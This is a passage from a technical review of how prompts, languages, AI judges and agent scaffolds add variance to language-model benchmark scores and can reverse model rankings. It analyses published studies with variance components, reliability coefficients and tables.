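The formulas can also mislead by giving every language equal weight, since a company with nine tenths of its users in English should care mostly about English. They use one value of MP for every pair of models, but two versions of the same model may react to prompts in similar ways, which would make the difference between them vary less than the formula predicts. Languages are also hard to treat as independent draws, because a model that is weak in one language with little training text is probably weak in other such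 languages.

### Components from three or four levels

The developer must estimate the components to use these formulas, and the 64-run crossing can serve as the G study. Each combination of version and prompt occurs in four languages, so the mean square for the model-by-prompt interaction should be about E + 4MP = 32. The mean square for the residual after all the main effects and two-way interactions should be about E = 16. Subtracting 16 from 32 and dividing by 4 gives MP = 4. The same method gives ML and PL.

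None of the smaller plans can estimate these variance components separately. In a Latin square, parts of all three interactions go into the same error mean square. When every shared condition has a new prompt and a new language, the developer can't separate the prompt's effect on the difference between A and B from the language's effect. The developer can still get a valid standard error from the sixteen differences between A and B without estimating any components.

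Even the full crossing is limited by having only one run in each cell. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that a single answer isn't enough to distinguish a model's particular reaction to a question from a lucky guess. Repeated runs with new seeds can distinguish the two.

The main weakness of the approach is that estimates from so few levels are very uncertain. The model-by-prompt mean square in the crossing has nine degrees of freedom. If its expected value is 32, it will fall between about 10 and 68 in 95 percent of experiments. Even a developer who knew E exactly could get an estimate of MP anywhere from −1.6 to 12.9 when the true value is 4. About one experiment in seven would give a negative estimate. Variances can't be negative, and Verhelst reports that researchers usually treat small negative estimates as zero. A developer who did this would wrongly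 conclude that one prompt is enough.

Estimates of the variance from a facet's main effect are less precise, because their precision depends only on the number of levels. The table shows the 95 percent interval for a variance as a multiple of its estimate in the best case, where the levels are independent, the effects are normally distributed and there is no other error.

| Levels | Lower limit | Upper limit |
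|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 14 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.8 |

The November 2026 tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* illustrates the problem with simulated data, so its estimates don't describe any real model. Three imaginary language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English, using four versions of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The requests are the object of measurement. The estimated variance component is 0.077 for model strictness (95 percent interval 0.020 to 4.136) and 0.053 for prompts (0.016 to 0.996). The tutorial advises using six to ten paraphrases of a prompt, which are easy to add, and treating the models as fixed if only a few are available.

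The same tutorial shows why an evaluator might accept this uncertainty. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt have a median agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is only 0.74 when other prompts and models count as possible raters. Five runs of the same model and prompt raise it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

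Variance components can't reveal an error that all the raters share. A comparison with human ratings showed that the simulated models all score longer requests higher than humans do, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. The variance analysis counts this bias as part of the real differences between requests, which makes the ratings look more reliable.

Having few levels is somewhat less of a problem when comparing AI models, because main effects cancel when the models share the same conditions, and only interactions with the model matter. Adding models also provides more degrees of freedom for estimating these interactions. Four models and four prompts give nine degrees of freedom for the model-by-prompt interaction (MP), as many as ten levels give for a main effect. But this assumes that the four models react independently, and versions of one model may not.

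Estimates from one setting may also not hold in another. Brennan reports a study that measured 40 people's blood pressure three times each in a laboratory, at home and at work. The variance component for repeated systolic readings of the same person was 23 in the laboratory and 229 at home. One reading was enough in the laboratory, while home measurements needed at least six. Similarly, variance components estimated from multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how many prompts an evaluation of agents needs.

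### Judges, prompts and questions in three benchmarks

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, April 2026) applied the theory to real language models on a larger scale. It treated prompts and questions as sampled, and models and temperature as fixed.

One of the benchmarks was AILuminate, which tests whether models' answers are safe. Messing had three AI judges rate 141 answers by four models to 36 prompts, using five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repeats. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8 percent of the variance of the average score. Disagreement between judges over particular answers added 16.7 percent, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording added 12.4 percent. The wording on its own added less than 0.5 percent.

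The D study then projected the standard error of other plans. Three judges with three wordings would lower the error by 49 percent compared with one judge and one wording, but would take nine times as many calls. Using all five wordings with eight repeats would take 120 times as many calls as the simplest plan and lower the error by only about 5 percent more.

The judge components are estimated from only three judges, so they are as uncertain as the table above indicates. The combined share of the judge-related terms was 73 percent with all three judges and between 68 and 83 percent when any one was left out. No single judge was responsible for the result, but three different judges might have agreed with each other more closely, or less.

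All the judges also rated the same 141 answers, so Messing's safety analysis doesn't measure how much the scores would change if the models answered again. Verhelst illustrates this problem with the example of a jury that hears each young musician play a piece once. If the performance goes badly, every juror gives a low mark, and nobody can tell from their agreement that the musician had an off day.

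For MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, Messing used 200 questions, four prompt wordings and three models. Differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving prompts together made up 2.7 percent. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across the four wordings.

A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were so long that they were cut off at the length limit. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Counting the incomplete answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7 to 70 percent. The conclusion that prompts hardly matter therefore depends on which prompts the universe includes. Excluding the fifth wording is reasonable for measuring what models know, but less so for predicting how they will do with careless users'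 prompts.

These percentages describe the error in an average score. The error in a comparison between models breaks down differently, because question difficulty cancels when the models answer the same questions. Each model's particular strengths and weaknesses across questions remain, and these made up 10.5 percent of the MMLU variance.

Messing also tested how often the usual 95 percent confidence intervals contain the correct value. Three AI judges rated 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Each judge rated every pair with five wordings of the instructions, and the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and wording counted as the correct value. Intervals from one judge with one wording contained the correct value reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed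 the intervals without correcting for that judge's preferences. Intervals that included the variation between judges and wordings contained the correct value at least 95 percent of the time.

In the safety study and a study of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. The published intervals for the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 clearly separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, but a reanalysis that treated scaffolds as a sample separated none.

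The corrected intervals can be too wide when an evaluator wants results only for a fixed panel of judges, because they also allow for new judges. In Messing's simulations of this case, they contained the correct value 99 to 100 percent of the time. An evaluator who uses them for a fixed panel will miss some real differences.

### Predicting the runs nobody made

Variance components describe how much scores vary, but they don't predict the result of a particular combination that nobody has run. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which predicts such results for one model at a time. It estimates the model's score with each of a hundred or more prompt templates after running less than 5 percent of the combinations of template and question.

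The simplest version uses the Rasch model from educational testing. Each template has a quality *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*, and the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*)).

A template with a quality of 1.0 has a 69 percent chance of producing a correct answer to a question with a difficulty of 0.2. The software estimates quality and difficulty from the answers it has. It then scores each template by combining the actual answers with the predicted chances for the questions that weren't run with that template. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so that answers for one template help estimate the quality of similar ones.

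PromptEval balances its runs as a Latin square does, but only approximately. Each template gets about the same number of questions, and each question appears with about the same number of templates. Choosing runs purely at random would leave some templates with very few answers.

On MMLU, the method accurately estimated the spread of scores across 100 templates using only as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. To estimate the median template's score, 200 answers were often enough, less than 1 percent of all the combinations for an average MMLU subject. The scores of the best and worst templates were harder to estimate.

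The Rasch model is additive on the logit scale. It assumes that a better template helps with every question, so it cannot represent a template that suits algebra but not history. Maia Polo and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of templates and questions grow, but only if the statistical model is correct. The method also assumes a fixed pool of templates. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers the case where a developer instead tunes the prompt and reports the best prompt's score, which is partly luck.

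Later methods also use the results of other models. *N$^2$* (2025) reused the PromptEval data, which cover 15 models and 57 MMLU subjects, and predicted missing results from similar models and subjects. The predictions recovered the distribution of scores even when 30 percent of the entries were missing.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies the idea to whole benchmarks. Its table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks had scores in 7.6 percent of the cells. Roughly two numbers per model and two per benchmark can describe the pattern in these scores. But the empty cells are not a random sample, because popular models and benchmarks have more results. The published scores also come from different prompts and scaffolds, so predictions of the missing scores can confound differences between models with differences in prompts and scaffolds, a problem that balanced plans prevent.

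Treating predictions as real scores can bias a comparison. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by checking the predictions against real answers. Suppose the predictions for a new model average 72 percent over a thousand questions. The evaluator runs the model on a random hundred of them, and it scores 70 percent where the predictions average 73. The predictions are 3 points too high on those hundred, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 69 percent. To keep the check fair, the software predicts each of the hundred answers without using that answer.

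The correction works even when the predictions are poor, although the intervals then narrow only a little. On five benchmarks, the method made confidence intervals up to 30 percent narrower than those from ordinary averages of the same number of answers. Filling in the gaps without the correction produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely. Fisch and colleagues also compared giving new models the same questions with giving them different ones. The choice made no difference for estimating a single model's accuracy, but using the same questions gave the narrowest intervals for the difference between two new models.

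## Do prompts and languages change which model is best?

The choice between a Latin square, shared conditions and random conditions matters less if interactions are small. A new prompt wording can shift all models' scores equally, shift some models' scores more than others, or reverse the ranking of two models. Only the last two are interactions between model and prompt. Reports of "prompt sensitivity" often don't specify which of these happened.

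### Ten models and six wordings

All three effects occur in *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe a creature on an alien planet. The score is how many of ten features, such as body symmetry and metabolism, differ from what is typical on Earth. A higher score means a stranger creature, not necessarily a more capable model. *AlienBench* tested ten models with six wordings of the request. The table gives the average scores for four of the models and three of the wordings.

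| Model | Original wording | Wording A | Wording D | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.88 | 8.83 | 6.50 | 7.13 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.16 | 7.40 | 7.97 | 6.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 4.10 | 2.13 | 3.53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 3.43 | 2.97 | 2.44 |
| All ten models | 4.10 | 6.48 | 4.55 | 4.87 |

Wording A, a request for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth", raised all ten models' scores, by 2.4 points on average. The gains ranged from 1.0 point for GPT-6 Astra to 3.7 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the order of the models changed little. Its rank correlation with the order under the original wording was 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Wording D, a request to describe what the creature looks like and how it lives, put Mistral Large 4 ahead of Ministral and GPT-6 Luna ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

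In an analysis of variance of the sixty averages, models account for 62 percent of the variation, wordings for 24 percent, and the interaction and random error together for 14 percent. That 14 percent corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.74 points, and some of it is chance, because each new wording got only ten responses per model. If the ten features varied independently, chance would contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points, or less than half of that 14 percent. But features of the same creature may well be correlated, and then chance could explain more.

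Across the 15 pairs of wordings, the rank correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Early studies reported much larger effects. Messing reports that in 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone could change accuracy by 76 points, and Alzahrani and colleagues found that reordering the answer options could move a model by up to eight places on the MMLU leaderboard.

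In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the scoring was partly to blame. Many evaluators compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, or use a program that searches the answer for a fixed pattern. A model may get no credit for a correct answer in an unexpected form. The researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared these scoring methods with an AI judge that assessed the meaning of each answer.

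On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under the traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores. That is impossible with so small a standard deviation, so it is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

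The order of the models also became more stable. Under the traditional scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the order of four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge. The next table gives the average rank correlation between templates for these four models.

| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
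| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Much of the apparent interaction between model and prompt therefore came from the scoring, which fits Parupudi's finding that how the answer was extracted mattered more than the format. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the order of the four models still changed considerably. Adding three commercial models raised the rank correlation there to 0.90, probably because they were far ahead of the others with every template. A rank correlation can thus be high even when models of similar strength often switch places.

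Human annotators also checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. For 73 percent of the questions, the model was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was only 52 percent. A change of wording can therefore alter many individual answers while the average stays nearly constant, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats the difference between the variation in individual answers and the variation in the average as a measure of the interaction between question and template.

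An AI judge's results can also depend on how its prompt is worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five wordings of the same instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges scored 0.89 when they repeated their work with identical instructions, but averaged 0.40 across different wordings. People who rated answers under the same rewordings reached 0.80. In some settings, a new wording reversed the ranking of the models under evaluation. Hua and colleagues' judges had an easier task, because they only compared each answer with a correct one.

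### When rewording changes the order

Some newer studies find that rewording prompts mainly shifts models' scores in the same direction. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models lost accuracy when the researchers paraphrased the benchmark questions, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The models may have lost accuracy because they had seen the original questions in training. *Brittlebench* (2026), by contrast, found that rewording prompts without changing their meaning could substantially alter the rankings of current models, and that results still varied between prompts across model sizes and reasoning settings.

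*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' average behaviour on 262 paraphrased prompts. But each prompt had its own paraphrase, so the effects of favourable and unfavourable rewordings could cancel out, as they do in instance-level randomisation. A single phrase used in every prompt could still change the average.

In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen large language model scores*, Thelwall (2026) compared 58 similar prompts that asked models to rate the quality of journal articles. The ranking of the prompts for ChatGPT-4.1 mini was almost the reverse of their ranking for Gemma3 27b, which is a strong sign that prompt and model interact. This interaction doesn't necessarily change which model is better. For example, a model that scores 80 and 78 with two prompts beats one that scores 60 and 65 with the same prompts,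 although each does best with a different prompt.

The prompt that appears best may also rank first by chance. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) varied the random seed and the number of questions, and found that the top prompt could change between repeats even when their rank correlation was high.

*Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering* (Mastrokostas, Giarelis and Karacapilidis, 2026) tested 11 models with three prompts on six Greek datasets. One prompt only asked for the best answer, another first told the model it was a language model for Greek, and the third added a request to reason step by step. The table gives the accuracy of the three strongest models on Greek Truthful QA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

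| Model | Plain instruction | With a role | With a role and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.0 | 59.6 | 56.2 |
| Llama Krikri 8B | 37.8 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

The role lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 6.7 points and raised Llama Krikri's by 16.2, and Gemma replaced GPT-4o mini as the top model. Some of Krikri's gain may come from the scoring, because the program that extracted answers sometimes found no usable one.

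The prompt affected which model ranked first only on datasets where the top models were closer together. On the medical, civil service and education datasets, GPT-4o mini led by at least 8.9 points with every prompt. On the other three, it lost or shared first place under at least one prompt.

It is hard to say how far prompt sensitivity has fallen since 2023, because the studies use different tasks, prompts and scoring. Better scoring has removed many of the largest swings in results. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that newer models remain sensitive to other things, including the requested output format and the available tools. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open-weight models under small formatting changes, such as different letter case and separators, and found that no model family was always the least sensitive.

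Subasic and colleagues conclude that the problem affects both older and newer models, partly from comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. But that comparison measured how often the two models agreed with each other, which doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 is more consistent across wordings. The clearest evidence of reversals among recent models comes from *AlienBench*, which used a creative task with few repeats.

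### Sixteen models, three prompts and many lessons

*Knowledge without Wisdom* had sixteen models read transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and rate four aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. Each model did this with a basic prompt, one that explained the rating scale in more detail and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The study crossed models, prompts, aspects and transcripts, with one rating for each combination.

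The researchers compared each standardised rating with an estimate of how much the teacher had contributed to students' learning that year. They squared each difference and divided the variation in these squared errors among the factors. The analysis therefore shows what makes the models' errors larger or smaller, not how accurate the models are on a benchmark. The table gives the main effects of model and prompt and every interaction that includes both.

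| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7% | 2–18% |
| Prompt | 2% | 0–58% |
| Model by prompt | 2% | 0–4% |
| Model by prompt by aspect | 3% | 1–5% |
| Model by prompt by transcript | 14% | 4–17% |
| All four factors, plus random error | 24% | 6–29% |

The 14 percent means that changing the prompt might help model A more than model B on one lesson and help model B more on the next. Such effects largely average out over many transcripts, but adding transcripts does not average out the 2 percent for model by prompt.

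That 2 percent matters because the models themselves account for only 7 percent. Leaving aside the interactions that involve aspects and transcripts, the correlation between the models' average errors under two different prompts would be 7/(7 + 2) = 0.78. If the effects are normally distributed, about one pair of models in five would change order from one prompt to another. The wide intervals make this a rough estimate.

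The higher-order interactions also depend on what the models rate. In an analysis that kept the direction of each error, having the models rate seven aspects of teaching instead of four reduced the share for the model-by-prompt-by-transcript interaction from 13 to 4 percent.

The paper proves that no analysis can split the last row of the table into four-way interaction and random error. Each cell has its own value of both, but its single rating contains only their sum. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and independent from cell to cell, so their sum is also normal, with a variance equal to the two variances added together. Any set of ratings is therefore exactly as probable with an interaction variance of 20 and an error variance of 4 as with those values swapped. Separating the two would have required repeated ratings in each cell.

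### Three models in twelve languages

*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested reading comprehension in 12 languages. In one item, the text says that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took the test 40 times per language. The table gives their percentage accuracy in four of the languages.

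| Language | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Catalan | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Italian | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Turkish | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Average of all 12 | 81.4 | 83.2 | 79.0 |

Grok-3 leads GPT-4o by 9 points in English and trails it by 5 in Catalan. The average of the four scores is 88. GPT-4o averages 87 over the two languages, an effect of −1, and English averages 86.5 over the two models, an effect of −1.5. Adding both effects to the overall average predicts 85.5 for GPT-4o in English. The actual score is 82, so the interaction is −3.5 points. The interaction is also −3.5 for Grok-3 in Catalan, and it is +3.5 for Grok-3 in English and GPT-4o in Catalan.

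In the full table, the model-by-language interaction is typically 4.1 points (root mean square), compared with 1.7 points for the models' main effects. An evaluator who tested only one language would learn little about how these models rank on average. Even the overall winner depends on how the results are counted. Moskvina and colleagues put GPT-4o first, noting that it led outright in four languages, but Grok-3 has the higher average.

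The significance test strongly supports an interaction, though one of the groups it compares is human participants. It treats each repeated run of a model as another participant, so the result is good evidence about these particular items, but other items might favour different models in different languages.

All three models are old by now, and the interaction could be larger or smaller in current models, particularly if developers have improved performance in the weaker languages. *BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 languages and found that larger models had higher average scores but didn't always have smaller gaps between languages. Its main results are averages over all 17 languages, which hide any change in the models' ranking from one language to another.

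### Translations as interactions

A low score in one language can also come from a poor translation. The result is a prompt-by-language interaction, as with the faulty Spanish text in the developer's example. In a Latin square, this interaction can look like a difference between models.

*BenchMAX* shows how common such faults could be. Some of its tasks forbid certain words, such as "mileage" and "fuel" in a car advertisement. A program checks the answer and must be given the forbidden words as they appear in the translated prompt. After ordinary machine translation, Huang and colleagues could recover only 68 percent of these keywords in each of four languages. They raised this to between 90 and 95 percent by putting special symbols around the keywords before translation and trying a second kind of symbol where the first failed. Three native speakers then revised each text.

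With the simpler method, about a third of the keywords would have been missing, and the program could have marked good answers wrong. Tasks without keywords would not have had this problem. The harm depends on the combination of task and language, and it can affect every model.

The phrasing of a correct translation also affects scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. The usual scoring method uses the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer option. When the researchers instead used the best of several paraphrases of each option, the gap between the languages narrowed, usually because the higher score fell and the lower one rose. Part of the gap therefore came from the wording of the options. Probability-based scoring is especially sensitive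 to wording, so the effect may be smaller when models write out their answers.

The instructions may also be in a different language from the question. In *BenchMAX*'s tool-use tasks, the user's request is in one of 17 languages but the tool descriptions are always in English. A low score in Telugu could mean that the model has trouble with Telugu or with combining the two languages. An evaluator could separate these explanations by running both English and Telugu requests with English tool descriptions, then again with Telugu ones.

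### Prompts tuned for an older version

When developers compare a new version of a model with the old one, they often use a prompt written for the old one. If they chose that prompt as the best of many, it may suit the old version's quirks.

Suppose the developer tries ten prompts on the old version and keeps the best. The part of a prompt's effect that both versions share has a standard deviation of 2 points, and so does the part specific to each version. The old version's scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so tuning raises the old version's score by an average of 4.4 points. Only half of the variance is shared, so the same prompt raises the new version's score by an average of 2.2 points. If the new version is really 2 points better, it will look about 0.2 points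 worse on average.

None of these studies tuned a prompt on one version of a model and then compared that version with its successor, so it is unclear how large this bias is in practice. Thelwall's results suggest that it could be large for unrelated models, since the best prompts for Gemma3 27b were among the worst for ChatGPT-4.1 mini. In *AlienBench*, tuning would usually have done less harm, because wording A gave the highest score for eight of the ten models, all but GPT-6 Astra and Mistral Large 4. Tuning the prompt for Mistral Large 4 would have led to wording D, under which it beats Ministral by 1.5 points, although it trails Ministral by 0.5 points on average over the six wordings.

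The prompt can make a model adapted to one language look much better than a closely related general model, or hardly better at all. Mastrokostas and colleagues compared Llama Krikri 8B, a Greek adaptation of a Llama 3 model, with Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of the same size. On Greek Truthful QA, Krikri leads by only 0.6 points with the plain instruction but by 15.4 points with a prompt that gives the model a role. On DemosQA, a set of questions from Greek social media, the role instead shrinks Krikri's lead from 10 points to 3.8, and the lead falls to 1 point when the prompt also asks for reasoning.

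A developer can measure the bias by tuning one prompt for each version, with the same number of attempts for each, and then running both versions with both prompts on new questions. If the company would rewrite its prompt after an upgrade, the developer should compare the versions with each using its own prompt. Otherwise, both should use the old prompt.

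## Do scaffolds change which model is best?

Switching scaffolds can halve a model's score without changing which model is best. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of the tasks with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34 percent with a more general one. GPT-5 fell from 46 to 12 percent. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap stayed at 22. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, and its extra loss is an interaction between model and scaffold. If such interactions are common, a ranking of models may hold only for the scaffold used to produce it.

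### One model in nine scaffolds

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for interactions in the public SWE-bench leaderboards without running any models. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet has a range of 19.8 points across eight scaffolds, and the median range among models with at least two scaffolds is 15.6 points. The top thirty submissions score within 8.8 points of each other.

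To measure an interaction, the researchers needed two models that had both run in the same two scaffolds. The scaffold epam-ai-run beat sweagent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the interaction is 44 tasks. The leaderboard had enough data for nine such tests, and six remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. In two cases, the order of the two scaffolds reversed when the model changed. In one of them, the difference between Agentless and epam-ai-run changed by 75.5 tasks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

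These reversals are in the order of the scaffolds, not the models. As with prompts, two models can each do best with a different scaffold even though one of them scores higher than the other with both.

The significance tests also treat each submission's results as fixed, allowing only for the choice of tasks. Five pairs of model and scaffold have more than one submission, and scores for the same pair typically differ by 27 tasks, because of chance or changes to the scaffold. An interaction combines four scores instead of two, so this variation alone would typically produce an apparent interaction of about 27 × √2 = 38 tasks. The interaction of 44 tasks is hardly larger. It also relies on three submissions of epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Using the lowest score instead of their average would shrink the lead of 95 tasks to 30.

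The data are also observational. Teams choose a model and a scaffold together and tune one to the other, so a high score may reflect a team's effort. Liu and colleagues could not assign 54 percent of the Verified submissions to a single model, so the remaining submissions may not be representative.

### Sixteen parameters for twenty scores

Another result in the same paper seems to show the opposite. Liu and colleagues fitted an additive formula, with one effect per scaffold and one per model, to the 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models that were sufficiently connected. The formula explained 98.9 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.989).

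This is weak evidence for additivity because the formula has 16 parameters for 20 scores: one overall average, nine free scaffold effects and six free model effects. Fitted to 20 random numbers, it would explain 15/19, or 79 percent, of the variation on average. If real interactions varied independently from cell to cell, the estimated effects would absorb four fifths of their variation.

The usual adjustment for the number of parameters lowers R² to 0.95. The standard deviation of the residuals is then about 23 percent of that of the scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be 3.4 points, whereas neighbours among the top thirty typically differ by one task, or 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues use the fit to show that the scaffold effects span a range of the same order as the model effects (37.6 points against 47.9), not to argue for additivity.

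Larger analyses also find that an additive formula fits fairly well. *Model or Scaffold?* attributes 53 percent of the variance in ability on SWE-bench Verified to the model, 38 percent to the scaffold and 9 percent to the particular combination of the two. If these shares are right, the correlation between models' abilities in two scaffolds is 53/(53 + 9) = 0.85, and about one pair of models in six would change order from one scaffold to the other. But most of the models appear in only one scaffold, so the estimates that separate the model's share from the combination's share depend on the few that appear in several. The formula predicted the scores of held-out runs to within 4 to 7 points, which is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one but not to rank the leaders.

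*Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimated the abilities of 38 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from runs in many scaffolds. These estimates had a correlation of 0.974 with estimates from a single scaffold, Terminus 2. However, the two sets of estimates share much of their data, because the average model had run in only about three scaffolds, including Terminus 2.

### Reliable rankings of systems, unreliable rankings of models

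*Agent Evaluation Reliability* applied generalizability theory to 29,923 task attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks. It compared the reliability of ranking models with that of ranking systems, where a *system* is a model together with its scaffold. A ranking of systems only has to hold for other tasks of the same kind, while a ranking of models also has to hold in other scaffolds. The table gives both reliabilities for six of the benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

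| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability for models by less than 0.1 on every benchmark, because adding tasks only makes the measurements of the same model-scaffold pairs more precise.

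The study also estimated how well the models' results agree between two scaffolds when both use the same tasks. Agreement was lowest on Online Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95 percent interval 0.004 to 0.577), and highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947). The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions of the analysis. Low agreement can also mean that the models are nearly equal, since small differences are easily reversed.

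Combining the benchmarks gives a less extreme result. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation across models is 0.78 for general ability and 0.52 for particular strength on a benchmark. The model-by-scaffold interaction has a standard deviation of 0.36 for the part that recurs on every benchmark and 0.55 for the part specific to one. Squaring and adding each pair gives variances of 0.88 for the models and 0.43 for the interaction, so the correlation between models' abilities in two scaffolds on the same benchmark is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.43) = 0.67. If the effects are normally distributed, about one pair of models in four would change order between two scaffolds. The estimates have wide intervals, but they suggest more reversals than the one pair in six from *Model or Scaffold?*.

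### Experiments that cross models with scaffolds

Running every model in every scaffold avoids the problems of leaderboard data. Zhang and colleagues did this with three models that had almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard. They wrote three scaffolds. The minimal one kept the whole history in the prompt and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one compressed the history and retried failures, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each scaffold. The table gives the percentage solved.

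| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |

Each of the three models ranks first in one of the three scaffolds. Comparing each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds gives nine comparisons, and the models change order in six of them. But the gaps between the models are only 0.5 to 5 points.

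The two runs of a cell never differed by more than 1 point, so most of the reversals would probably recur if these 100 tasks were run again. That agreement is unusually close, since the variation Bjarnason and colleagues found over 500 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 2 to 4 points for a run of 100. The models could still rank differently on other tasks. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the gap between them has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

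Zhang and colleagues emphasise another number. The variance between scaffolds for a given model averages 18.48 squared points, and the variance between models in a given scaffold averages 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which crosses models with scaffolds on medical tasks, proves that the interaction enters both of these averages. Separating it out for the coding experiment gives 16.67 for the scaffolds' main effects, 0.56 for the models' main effects and 1.81 for the interaction:

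16.67 + 1.81 = 18.48

0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37

Three quarters of the apparent variance between models is therefore interaction. The ratio of 7.8 also depends on the choice of levels. The researchers picked models that were nearly equal and scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. If they had tested a weak model and a strong one in two similar scaffolds, the ratio would have been below 1. They restrict their thesis to models of comparable ability on long tasks and don't present the figure as universal.

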